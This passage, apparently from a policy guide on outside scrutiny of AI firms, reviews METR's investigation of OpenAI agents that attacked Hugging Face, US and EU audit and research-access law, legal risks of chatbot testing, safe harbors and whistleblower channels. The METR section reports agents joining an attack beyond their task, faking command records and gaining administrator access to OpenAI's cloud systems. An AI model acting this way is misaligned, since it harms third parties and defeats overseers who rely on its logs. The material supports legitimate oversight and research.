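The transcripts also showed that agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes the team found were small, obvious experiments, but they are a warning to future auditors, who will rely on the same kind of record.

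On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this selection, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler criterion, whether the agent had interacted with the board. The team then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It estimated from this that the agents in its collection produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Auditors who rely on files chosen by the company should try a similar check.

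#### Who controlled the scope and the report

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It agreed on seven questions with the investigators, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. The private version had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the report, so the team paraphrased the rest. In return, the report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI removed anything important without disclosure in the text. The investigators wrote that it had not.

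METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

#### What they could not check

The investigators could not run the internal prototype, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They could read what the model had done but could not test whether it would do the same under different conditions.

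The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned repairs were adequate, and what the agents did to OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37-page account, published the same day, covers the events before and after. METR's team had not seen that account and did not vouch for it. OpenAI had hired other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

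The team could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5 per cent of the agents also ran on. This was the weakest part of the method. The model made errors that took the team some time to notice, and its summaries often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The team saw no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule it out. A second analysis with another company's model would have been a sensible check.

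One of the gaps has since narrowed. METR announced in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### Which US states require an audit

OpenAI invited METR in but could have refused it access. Of the states with laws on frontier AI developers, only Illinois will require an independent audit.

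California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG. Both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Neither requires an outside audit. New York's bill originally did, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says legislators removed the requirement after months of negotiation in which the industry had heavy influence.

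Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US law to make large AI developers undergo third-party audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" (statute quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, they must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to a state agency and the attorney general (Cooley, 2026).

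Connecticut appears to have no equivalent duty, judging by the published comparisons. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a comprehensive law of this type, after California and New York. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, still listed only New York and Illinois as having followed California's model.

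The Carnegie report describes that model as letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what the companies say. The law firm Akerman finds no clear mechanism in California or New York for checking that a developer follows its own framework. They can both be right, because a state can question the reports it receives, but neither law requires anyone from outside to go into the company and compare those reports with its records. The Carnegie report itself says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

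Illinois's audit is narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues propose. It tests whether a company keeps its own commitments on catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or major property damage. A developer with a vague framework will pass more easily than one that made precise promises, so the first reports are best read alongside the framework. The audit would almost certainly not have covered GPT-4o's sycophancy, or most of the harms that ordinary users report.

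### Researchers' right to data in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to a company's data. It covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large".

A researcher applies to a national regulator, which decides whether the applicant and the project qualify. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, be able to keep the data secure, and publish the results free of charge. The project must study *systemic risks* in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights or public health, or the platform's measures against them. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if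 sharing the data would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. A separate part of Article 40 lets qualifying researchers, including some at non-profits, study data that is already public on the platform without this approval.

Article 40 covers AI features inside a designated service, although it was not written for chatbots. X is a designated platform, so a researcher could request data about the sexualised images that Grok posted there. X's designation does not automatically cover Grok's separate website and app, where the more explicit images appeared. A standalone chatbot comes under Article 40 only if the Commission designates it or a part of it, such as its search function. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well over the threshold for designation, but passing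 the threshold does not bring a service under Article 40 without a Commission decision. Researchers can check the Commission's current list of designated services before they apply.

Even then, Article 40 only provides data for a particular study. Researchers have no right under it to interview staff or inspect a company's decisions, so they could not have used it to conduct an investigation like METR's.

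### Criticisms and possible remedies

Auditors are often criticized for being paid by the companies they judge. METR's case shows that refusing payment only partly solves this problem. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a commenter argued that METR's access to future incidents depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. That point is sound, and the investigators' own admission about drafting supports it. The commenter also said that a report the company could redact should not be called independent at all. That goes too far, since OpenAI did not write the findings and some of them are embarrassing.

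A legal duty to be audited would stop a company from punishing critical auditors by refusing audits altogether, but the company could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one. Illinois has addressed only the first problem, because it leaves the developer to hire the auditor. Having a regulator or an industry fund choose and pay auditors would address the second, though someone would have to keep that body independent of the industry. Financial auditing has had conflicts of interest for decades despite repeated reforms, so disclosure requirements alone are unlikely to prevent them in AI auditing.

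The angriest comments on LessWrong were about the audit's narrow scope. One reader asked why nobody outside OpenAI was investigating the agents' takeover of its systems. Another thought METR should have withdrawn, or at least protested, when it couldn't see how the agents had first begun to cooperate. But if METR had withdrawn, the public would have been left with only OpenAI's report, which contains almost none of the models' actual reasoning, as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains. Accepting a narrow job is reasonable if the auditor publishes the limits, as METR did at length. For serious incidents, another commenter suggested a better model, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, which can ask questions without an airline's permission.

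Confidentiality clauses are harder to judge, because some secrets deserve protection. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably worry about the security of model weights held by an auditor. Working on the developer's premises, as METR's team did, reduces that risk.

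A clause that lets the company approve the text is harder to defend. In another review, METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain its open model gpt-oss for dangerous uses. METR had to submit its public post to OpenAI for approval, and disclosed this at the top of the post. A statement about redactions, like the one in the Hugging Face report, is a useful minimum, but readers have to trust the auditor's view of what was important. Illinois's rule that the state also receives the report is stronger, because an official can compare that report with the public version.

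Developers can also use an audit as advertising. Critics accused OpenAI of taking credit for an independent investigation while avoiding real scrutiny. OpenAI's technical report accurately described METR's work as an assessment of the models' behaviour during the incident. Exaggeration is more likely later, when marketers or politicians shorten that description to "independently investigated". A customer who sees such a phrase should ask for the audit report and first read the list of what the auditor did not examine. If the company won't provide the report, the customer should disregard the claim.

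## Legal risks of testing without permission

An invited auditor has a contract that sets out what they may do, but a pharmacist testing a chatbot through an ordinary account has only the terms of service, and some useful tests break them. The usual penalty is a closed account, and lawsuits are much rarer. Trying to make sexual images of children is the test that could most clearly be a crime in itself. US law matters most because most leading developers are American, but testers also have to obey the law where they live.

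### Breaking the terms of service

Anyone who opens an account agrees to a contract, which may forbid using a *jailbreak* (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards), sending questions by automated software, or giving a false identity. Asking a chatbot about ibuprofen and warfarin is ordinary use, but sending the question 5,000 times from a script may break the contract.

A company can sue for breach of contract, but it usually has to show that the breach caused a loss, and closing the account is much cheaper. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, most often by Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, one of Longpre's co-authors, who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Suspended researchers can lose hundreds of dollars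 in subscriptions, and blocks on their credit cards and email addresses make it hard to rejoin.

These accounts come from the researchers' own experience and informal conversations with colleagues. The researchers withheld most of the details to protect people's identities, so the accounts can't show how common bans are. They found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But they warn that fear of a ban may still lead researchers to choose milder subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images, in which case the worst faults would get the least outside attention.

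### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US anti-hacking law applies to people who access a computer "without authorization" or go beyond the access they have. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and a company can usually sue if it has lost at least $5,000. For years, some prosecutors and companies argued that breaking a website's terms made the access unauthorised, which would have turned a breach of contract into a federal crime.

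Two court decisions have greatly weakened that argument. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics wanted to create profiles of fictitious job seekers to test hiring websites for discrimination, although the sites' terms banned false information. A federal judge in Washington ruled in 2020 that breaking a public website's terms would not by itself be a crime under the Act. He then dismissed the case because the researchers' plans would not violate the law they were challenging. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling.

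Lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia took money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether a written policy can put data off limits or only a technical barrier can.

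By this reasoning, a pharmacist who questions a chatbot through their own account probably does not violate the Act, even if the terms forbid testing. By contrast, someone who guesses another customer's password, or exploits a bug to read other people's chats, has entered a part of the system that was closed to them.

Testing a platform after being banned from it is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court in California held that a company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it in writing to stop and blocked its internet addresses. The same court ruled in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not break the Act. Such scraping can still breach a contract, however. LinkedIn later won on its contract claim, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

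The courts have not settled whether coaxing a model past its safeguards counts as bypassing an access restriction, but developers may argue that it does. In 2024 OpenAI accused The New York Times of having "hacked" its products, because the newspaper had got ChatGPT to reproduce its articles as evidence for a copyright lawsuit. The newspaper replied that it had simply used the product to look for copying. OpenAI made the accusation in a motion to dismiss parts of that lawsuit, not in a hacking claim of its own.

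### Bypassing technical locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software counts as such a work, so breaking the encryption on a model or an app could violate section 1201 even if the tester copies nothing. The US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years. Security research already has one, and AI researchers asked for another to cover tests for bias and other harmful output.

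The Office refused in 2024, partly because it thought that common testing methods did not break section 1201 in the first place. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, it named three:

- prompts that bypass an AI system's guardrails
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
- getting round limits on how fast a user can send requests

The Center's post is by people involved with the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that had asked for this clarification. They have reason to present it as a victory, but they are frank about what the researchers didn't get. The Office's view gives a tester a good argument if a company threatens to sue, but it isn't an exemption. Breaking encryption to study a chatbot's bias is probably still illegal, because the existing exemption covers security research.

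The clarification also does not cover other laws. Opening a new account after a ban may be legal under section 1201, but it would probably breach the terms of service, and after *Power Ventures* it could lead to a hacking claim. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

### Defamation

Defamation law applies to what a tester publishes. "The chatbot missed the warning in 15 per cent of replies to cleaners" is a factual claim that the tester can support with saved replies. "The company doesn't care whether cleaners die" is much harder to defend, because transcripts cannot prove what managers think.

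Where a company sues for defamation can matter as much as what the writer said. In the US, a company that is a public figure has to prove that the statement was false and that the writer knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility. In England and Ireland, the writer normally has to prove that the statement was true. The social media company X has sued the American watchdog Media Matters in Ireland over an article that X calls defamatory. In December 2025, a US federal appeals court allowed that case to continue (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). The court found that Media Matters had waited too long to try to move the dispute to California, and did not decide whether the article was accurate.

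### When the test itself is a crime

No research purpose makes it safe to generate sexual images of children. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) confirms that creating or possessing them is illegal there, even when AI makes them. US federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child, and it has no general exemption for researchers. It has a narrow defence for people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. This may help someone who receives such an image by accident, but not someone who set out to make one.

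Developers face the same problem. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they try to test whether a model can produce this material. As a result, they can't properly check whether their safeguards work.

Since 29 June 2026, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed ministers to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Testers are protected only after Parliament has approved the regulations and a minister has authorised them, which may involve paying a fee and accepting conditions. Breaking those conditions could become a crime. In *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, the government's examples of likely testers are AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online. An independent researcher might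 not qualify.

The same Act creates an offence of possessing a tool made or adapted to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. It is aimed at people who specially adapt models for this purpose, so possessing an ordinary image generator would not be enough.

The planned defence also covers fake intimate images of adults, because making or requesting them without consent is a crime in England and Wales. A researcher there testing whether a chatbot will undress people in photographs should use their own picture or one of an adult who has agreed to the test.

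### The safe harbor proposal of 2024

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises to good-faith researchers. Both would cover tests for any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and dangerous advice as well as security holes.

The *legal safe harbor* is a company's promise not to sue researchers. The company would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that prohibit the test. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw protection when it disliked a finding.

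A researcher with that promise could still lose their account, so under the *technical safe harbor* the company also promises not to penalise accounts for good-faith research. The paper suggests two ways to do this. In the first, a university or non-profit would vouch for researchers in advance, give them access under its own keys, and answer for any misuse. In the second, the company could still suspend an account but would have to offer a transparent appeal and restore the account if the work proved legitimate.

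In return, researchers would have duties taken from ordinary security research:

- Test only the systems that the policy covers.
- Report a flaw promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- Do not disrupt the service, destroy data or invade anyone's privacy.
- If other people's data appears, stop, report it at once and delete every copy.

Several companies already ran programmes that gave selected researchers access, sometimes with free credits. Longpre and colleagues judged these insufficient because the company chose who got in and could favour people who shared its outlook or knew its staff. Some applicants never received an answer. Longpre and colleagues also had a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped. That is weak evidence of favouritism, but a company that chooses its own testers has a conflict of interest whether or not it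 plays favourites. Access programmes can give researchers more than an ordinary account does, but they are a poor substitute for letting people test without first needing the company's approval.

A company's promise could not waive criminal law or bind anyone else, so the paper also asked governments to protect responsible testing for illegal content.

### What has been adopted

The US Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers predates the proposal and is still the main federal protection. It defines such research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", which probably excludes a serious flaw such as a chatbot giving cleaners worse advice than nurses. In *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026), Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply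 to all AI research". HackerOne, which runs programmes through which companies invite people to find flaws, had asked the department for clearer guidance on AI.

The same policy narrows the gap by directing prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking a website's terms, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites. But it binds only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue and states can still bring charges.

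HackerOne published its own standard promise for AI research, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, on 20 January 2026. Companies that run programmes on its platform can adopt it. Those that do exempt good-faith researchers from conflicting terms of service, agree not to sue or report them, and confirm their good faith if someone else sues them. The promise covers unintended outcomes as well as security flaws, so it could protect the pharmacist's test.

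HackerOne's safe harbor statement protects only research on systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and only if the researcher reports the work to that company while the programme is active. Suppose a bank adopts the statement for a chatbot that runs on another company's model. The bank's promise not to sue doesn't bind the model's developer, which could still close the researcher's account. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* also explains that adopting the statement doesn't add to the products open to testing, so a badge on a company's page doesn't give researchers permission to test everything it sells.

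Leading developers have kept more control. OpenAI widened its safe harbor in response to an early draft of the 2024 proposal to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, but Longpre and colleagues still found its scope unclear. OpenAI also picks the outside testers for its red-teaming network and commissions their work, according to Johnson, and has a separate application route for research on safety and misuse.

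Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) promises not to sue researchers who look for technical vulnerabilities in its websites and computer systems. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with what the models say. Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks and other safety problems, but the invitation doesn't promise legal protection.

| | Proposal by Longpre and colleagues | HackerOne's statement, where a company adopts it | Anthropic's disclosure policy |
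|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or biased answers | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
| Promise not to sue | Yes | Yes | Yes, for research into technical security holes |
| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Company and researcher should agree, according to HackerOne's guidance | Anthropic alone |
| Account bans | Promise not to penalise good-faith research, with an appeal | No explicit promise | No explicit promise |

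Disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protection of security research, examined ten bills from seven states in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four of them are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of them creates liability for researchers or a safe harbor for authorised security research that uses a frontier model.

In most of the bills, the catastrophic risks that large developers must plan for include cyberattacks. Disclose.io worries that this duty gives developers another reason to block requests that look like hacking, even from people hired to test a client's defences. It presents this as its own inference, and developers were refusing such requests before any of the bills existed. The thresholds are also far above anything an ordinary test could cause. California's, for example, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,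 or more than $1 billion in damage.

Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack is the most carefully worded. It covers access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system, so an authorised test isn't a cyberattack, even if an AI agent carries it out unsupervised. California's definition lacks this condition and could in principle include such a test. But Connecticut's wording doesn't stop a developer from treating an authorised test as misuse, and it offers little to uninvited researchers, who have no authorisation.

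### Lawsuits, visa bans and subpoenas

X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023. The Center had scraped posts for reports that criticised X for leaving hateful and false content online. X said the scraping broke its terms of service, and accused the Center of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X claimed to have lost tens of millions of dollars.

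A federal judge dismissed the case on 25 March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X had not claimed that the reports were defamatory, but it wanted compensation for advertisers' reactions to them. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported the Center in court alongside other civil liberties groups, had argued that companies should not be able to use contract claims in this way. X said it would appeal.

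The decision is encouraging for researchers, but it doesn't make scraping lawful in general. A company that could show direct damage, such as an overloaded server, would have a stronger case. Defendants also have to pay legal costs long before a case is decided, even if they eventually win. Media Matters laid off staff in May 2024 and blamed several legal attacks, including X's.

The US government has also acted against foreign researchers. In May 2025 it announced visa restrictions on foreigners it considered responsible for censoring Americans. That December it barred five Europeans, including a former EU commissioner and the Center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed. The State Department said they had pressured American platforms to suppress opinions they disliked. Ahmed, a British citizen with permanent US residence, sued, arguing that the government was punishing him for his speech. On 25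 December a judge temporarily blocked the authorities from detaining him. The measures concerned social media moderation rather than AI testing, but some of the same organisations do both, so researchers without US citizenship have to take this risk into account.

In 2025, as part of a lawsuit that Elon Musk had brought to stop its restructuring, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the non-profits, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home and that it sought private messages about California's AI safety bill. The head of another, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI wanted to know whom the group had talked to about the restructuring. Both men saw the subpoenas as intimidation.

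Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are normal in litigation. Encode had filed a brief that supported part of Musk's case, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. Encode and the Midas Project denied that he was. Asking about funding was reasonable in that lawsuit, but asking about contacts with lawmakers over a separate bill is much harder to justify on those grounds. A small group that receives a subpoena has to pay a lawyer to answer it, even though a subpoena is not an accusation of wrongdoing, and the group's notes and messages may end up in court.

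### Would a safe harbor shelter misuse?

Developers have good reason to worry that anyone they catch breaking a safeguard will claim to be a researcher. The legal promise deals with this fairly simply by basing protection on what the person did, so it would not cover someone who sold a jailbreak, kept other people's data or demanded money for their silence. Terms of service are also less likely to deter criminals than academics, so the present rules may discourage careful testers more than attackers.

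The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company often has to decide about an account before it knows who is using it. Someone who asks for fifty versions of a scam email could be committing fraud or measuring how often the model refuses. Having universities approve testers in advance would help, but it would leave out many journalists and ordinary users, and thieves would target the approved accounts. Attackers have already stolen one of METR's keys.

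For most subjects, suspending an account first and hearing an appeal quickly would work better than requiring an agreement before testing. The company could act against a real attacker, and a researcher would lose days instead of the whole project. For a few subjects, such as how to make a dangerous virus, a single good answer could do great harm, so a company can reasonably require an agreement first. That risk is a poor reason to require one for tests of bias, flattery or drug advice.

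### Checklist before testing

1. Write down the question, the date and how the answer could protect people. This record is useful evidence of good faith.
2. Save dated copies of the terms of service, the usage policy and any safe harbor. Check whether the safe harbor covers the model's answers or only security holes, and who decides what counts as good faith.
3. Find out who owns the product and who owns the model behind it. Permission from one does not bind the other.
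4. List every act that might cause trouble, such as automation, false identities, extra accounts, jailbreaks or scraping. Drop any that the question doesn't need.
5. For the rest, decide whether to ask for written permission. Asking can bring protection, but a refusal will make it harder to defend going ahead.
6. Use only your own accounts and data, or those of people who have agreed. Stop if a stranger's data appears.
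7. Rule out any prompt meant to produce sexual images of children, and any intimate image of a real adult who has not consented. Get legal advice beforehand on what to do if one appears by accident.
8. Keep copies of the results outside the account, and don't risk an account that other work depends on.
9. Find out who would pay for a lawyer. A university or news organisation may cover approved work but not a private project.
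10. If you are not a citizen of the country where you live or plan to travel, ask an immigration lawyer about the risk before you publish.
11. Keep funding records in order, and write messages about the project on the assumption that a court may read them.
12. Decide who will hear about a serious flaw first, and when.
13. If the company bans you or tells you in writing to stop, pause the test and speak to a lawyer before you open another account.

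## Keeping a reporter's identity secret

Lawsuits, visa bans and subpoenas need a named target, so some people will report a harm only if their name stays secret. AI reporting channels are too new to show how much difference secrecy makes. The best evidence comes from aviation and company hotlines.

### What happened when pilots lost secrecy

In 1997, a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports from pilots and others. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007). In 2001, parliament made it illegal for the authority to disclose reports. Over the next two years, reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 per cent, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper that Denmark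 presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

Secrecy can't explain the whole rise, because the same law also made reporting compulsory and barred prosecutions based on the reports. The earlier fall is better evidence that secrecy affects reporting, since neither of those rules existed yet. Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern in other confidential systems, where reporting dropped sharply or almost stopped once court proceedings threatened to reveal who had filed reports.

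In the US, pilots can report to the space agency NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. The system was set up after a 1974 crash near Washington killed 92 people. United Airlines had already reported an incident that foreshadowed the crash, but the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information, according to *Secret is safe*, from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA has collected more than 2 million reports since 1976, according to its *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

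The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the confidentiality rules for safety reports sent to NASA. Each form has a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA can use it to contact the reporter with questions, then stamps it with the time and returns it without keeping a copy. Its analysts also delete anything else that might identify the reporter or other people in the report. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot can avoid a fine or suspension by producing the stamped strip, but only if the violation was accidental, the pilot reported it within 10 days, and the FAA hasn't found another violation by that pilot in the past five years.

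As an exception to confidentiality, NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name still on them. The FAA states that nobody has breached the reporting system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

Company hotlines provide weaker evidence. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, about 52 per cent of US reports in a 2025 survey by NAVEX, which sells hotline software, were anonymous. The figure does not show how many of these people would have stayed silent without anonymity. Their caution is understandable, since companies upheld 16 per cent of complaints about retaliation, against a median of 44 per cent for reports in general, according to NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). Some of the retaliation complaints were probably weak, but companies may also be reluctant to find fault with their own managers.

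### Anonymous, pseudonymous and confidential reports

A *pseudonymous* report falls between an anonymous and a confidential one. The reporter uses an invented name or a case number, so the recipient can write to them without knowing who they are.

| Form | Credibility | Follow-up | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Depends entirely on the evidence | Usually impossible | Hard to claim without proof of who sent the report |
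| Pseudonymous | Can improve as the reporter answers questions | Possible while the reporter keeps the login details | The login details can help to prove who sent it |
| Confidential | The recipient can check the reporter's job and access | Easy | Easiest to claim, because the recipient can confirm who reported |

Investigators tend to take the same allegation more seriously when the reporter is named, though the difference is smaller when they can have a two-way conversation with an anonymous reporter. EU whistleblower law still protects people who report anonymously and are later identified by their employer, provided they meet its other conditions.

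A court may be able to override a promise of confidentiality, so reporters should ask beforehand what the recipient would do if subpoenaed. NASA addresses this problem by returning the identification strip to the reporter, who keeps it as proof of the report, so NASA has no name to hand over.

### How an identity leaks

A chatbot developer's logs can link each prompt to an account, and the account to an email address or bank card. If a tester publishes an unusual prompt word for word, the developer's staff can search the logs for it and find the account. A colleague who is willing to be identified could reproduce the result with different wording and publish that version instead. Readers would not see the original exchange, so the tester should keep it for a trusted recipient to check.

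Transcripts can identify a user even if they typed no personal details in that conversation, because a chatbot with memory may mention their child, town or illness from an earlier chat. Files can also identify the reporter. A document may record its author, a photograph may record where it was taken, and a screenshot may show a username or an open browser tab. Deleting a file's metadata protects the reporter but removes evidence of when and how the file was made, so cleaning a copy and keeping the original somewhere safe is better.

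Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to EU whistleblower law, warn that employers may monitor work email and devices. They suggest that photographing a screen with a personal phone, with its Wi-Fi off, is generally safer than taking a screenshot at work. A photograph won't hide that the employee opened the document, though, and some companies give each reader a slightly different copy to trace leaks. People should also get legal advice before copying anything.

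### From 40 possible sources to three

The facts in a report can identify its source even if the files contain no identifying data. Suppose an employee of the company behind the pharmacist's chatbot wants to report that the chatbot was released despite a bad test result. Forty people saw the memo with the result. Twelve of them attended the meeting where managers approved the release. Three of those twelve also know that someone deleted the result from a draft of the public safety report.

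| What the employee reports | Possible sources | What it would show, if true |
|---|---|---|
| The memo | 40 | The company knew about the bad result |
| The memo and the meeting | 12 | Managers discussed the result and approved the release anyway |
| The memo, the meeting and the deletion | 3 | Someone also hid the result from the public |

Leaving out the meeting but keeping the deletion would not help, because the deletion alone narrows the possible sources to the same three people. The employee has to remove the most revealing detail first, and here that detail is also the most serious allegation.

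An employee who reports that a paragraph was deleted from a draft safety report can stay anonymous to the company by telling a regulator everything and agreeing on what the company may learn. The regulator could then demand all drafts of the company's safety reports from the past year and find the deletion itself. A request for only that paragraph of that draft would reveal who the employee is.

A company can quickly narrow down even a group of 40 possible reporters by checking its computer logs. In 2017, US investigators looking for the source of a leaked intelligence report found that six people had printed it. Only one of the six, a contractor named Reality Winner, had emailed the news outlet from a work computer.

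### How a sound channel works

1. **Encrypted submission.** The reporter uses a personal device away from the office network, and the form encrypts the report so that only the staff who handle it can read it. Encryption hides the contents but not the visit to the website, so the channel should also work with Tor, free software that conceals a user's internet address, and should not log visitors' addresses.
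2. **A reply box.** The system gives the reporter a random case number and password. The reporter logs in later to read questions and answer them, without giving a name or email address. Anyone who loses the password also loses contact, so the form should explain this before they submit.
3. **Separation of identity from content.** The first person to read the report moves any names and contact details to a separate, locked file and cleans the metadata from a working copy. Investigators see only that copy.
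4. **Limited access.** A few named people can open the original, and the system records each time they do. They need the reporter's consent to share anything that might identify them.
5. **Deletion.** Staff delete the identity file once nobody needs it for follow-up, and the original on a date announced in advance. Backups and forwarded emails count too. The reporter should receive a dated receipt before this happens, because they may need to prove later that they reported.

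Keeping a reporter's identity separate from the report matters most in a company's internal reporting channel, such as the anonymous one California requires large AI developers to have, because the people who read a report may work with those it accuses. A channel also has to be easy to find. ASIC (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, found that 36 per cent of the companies it surveyed had no dedicated webpage for whistleblowers and 20 per cent had no dedicated hotline.

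### The European AI Office's tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, launched a whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. People with a professional connection to those companies, or to certain other AI businesses that the Office supervises, can use it. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as examples.

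People who report to the EU's AI Office can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, a secure inbox lets them answer questions and follow progress without giving their name. The Office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It then has three months to report back on what it has done, or six in exceptional cases.

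AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, gave limited advice on the tool's policies, so it isn't neutral. It found the design promising but could not verify that the protections worked in practice.

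For the first eight months, whistleblowers relied mainly on secrecy. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's ban on retaliation has explicitly covered reports of AI Act breaches. Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether the ban also covers reports of dangers from a model used only inside a company, like the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. People in the US can use the tool too, but the Office can't protect them from retaliation, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* points out.

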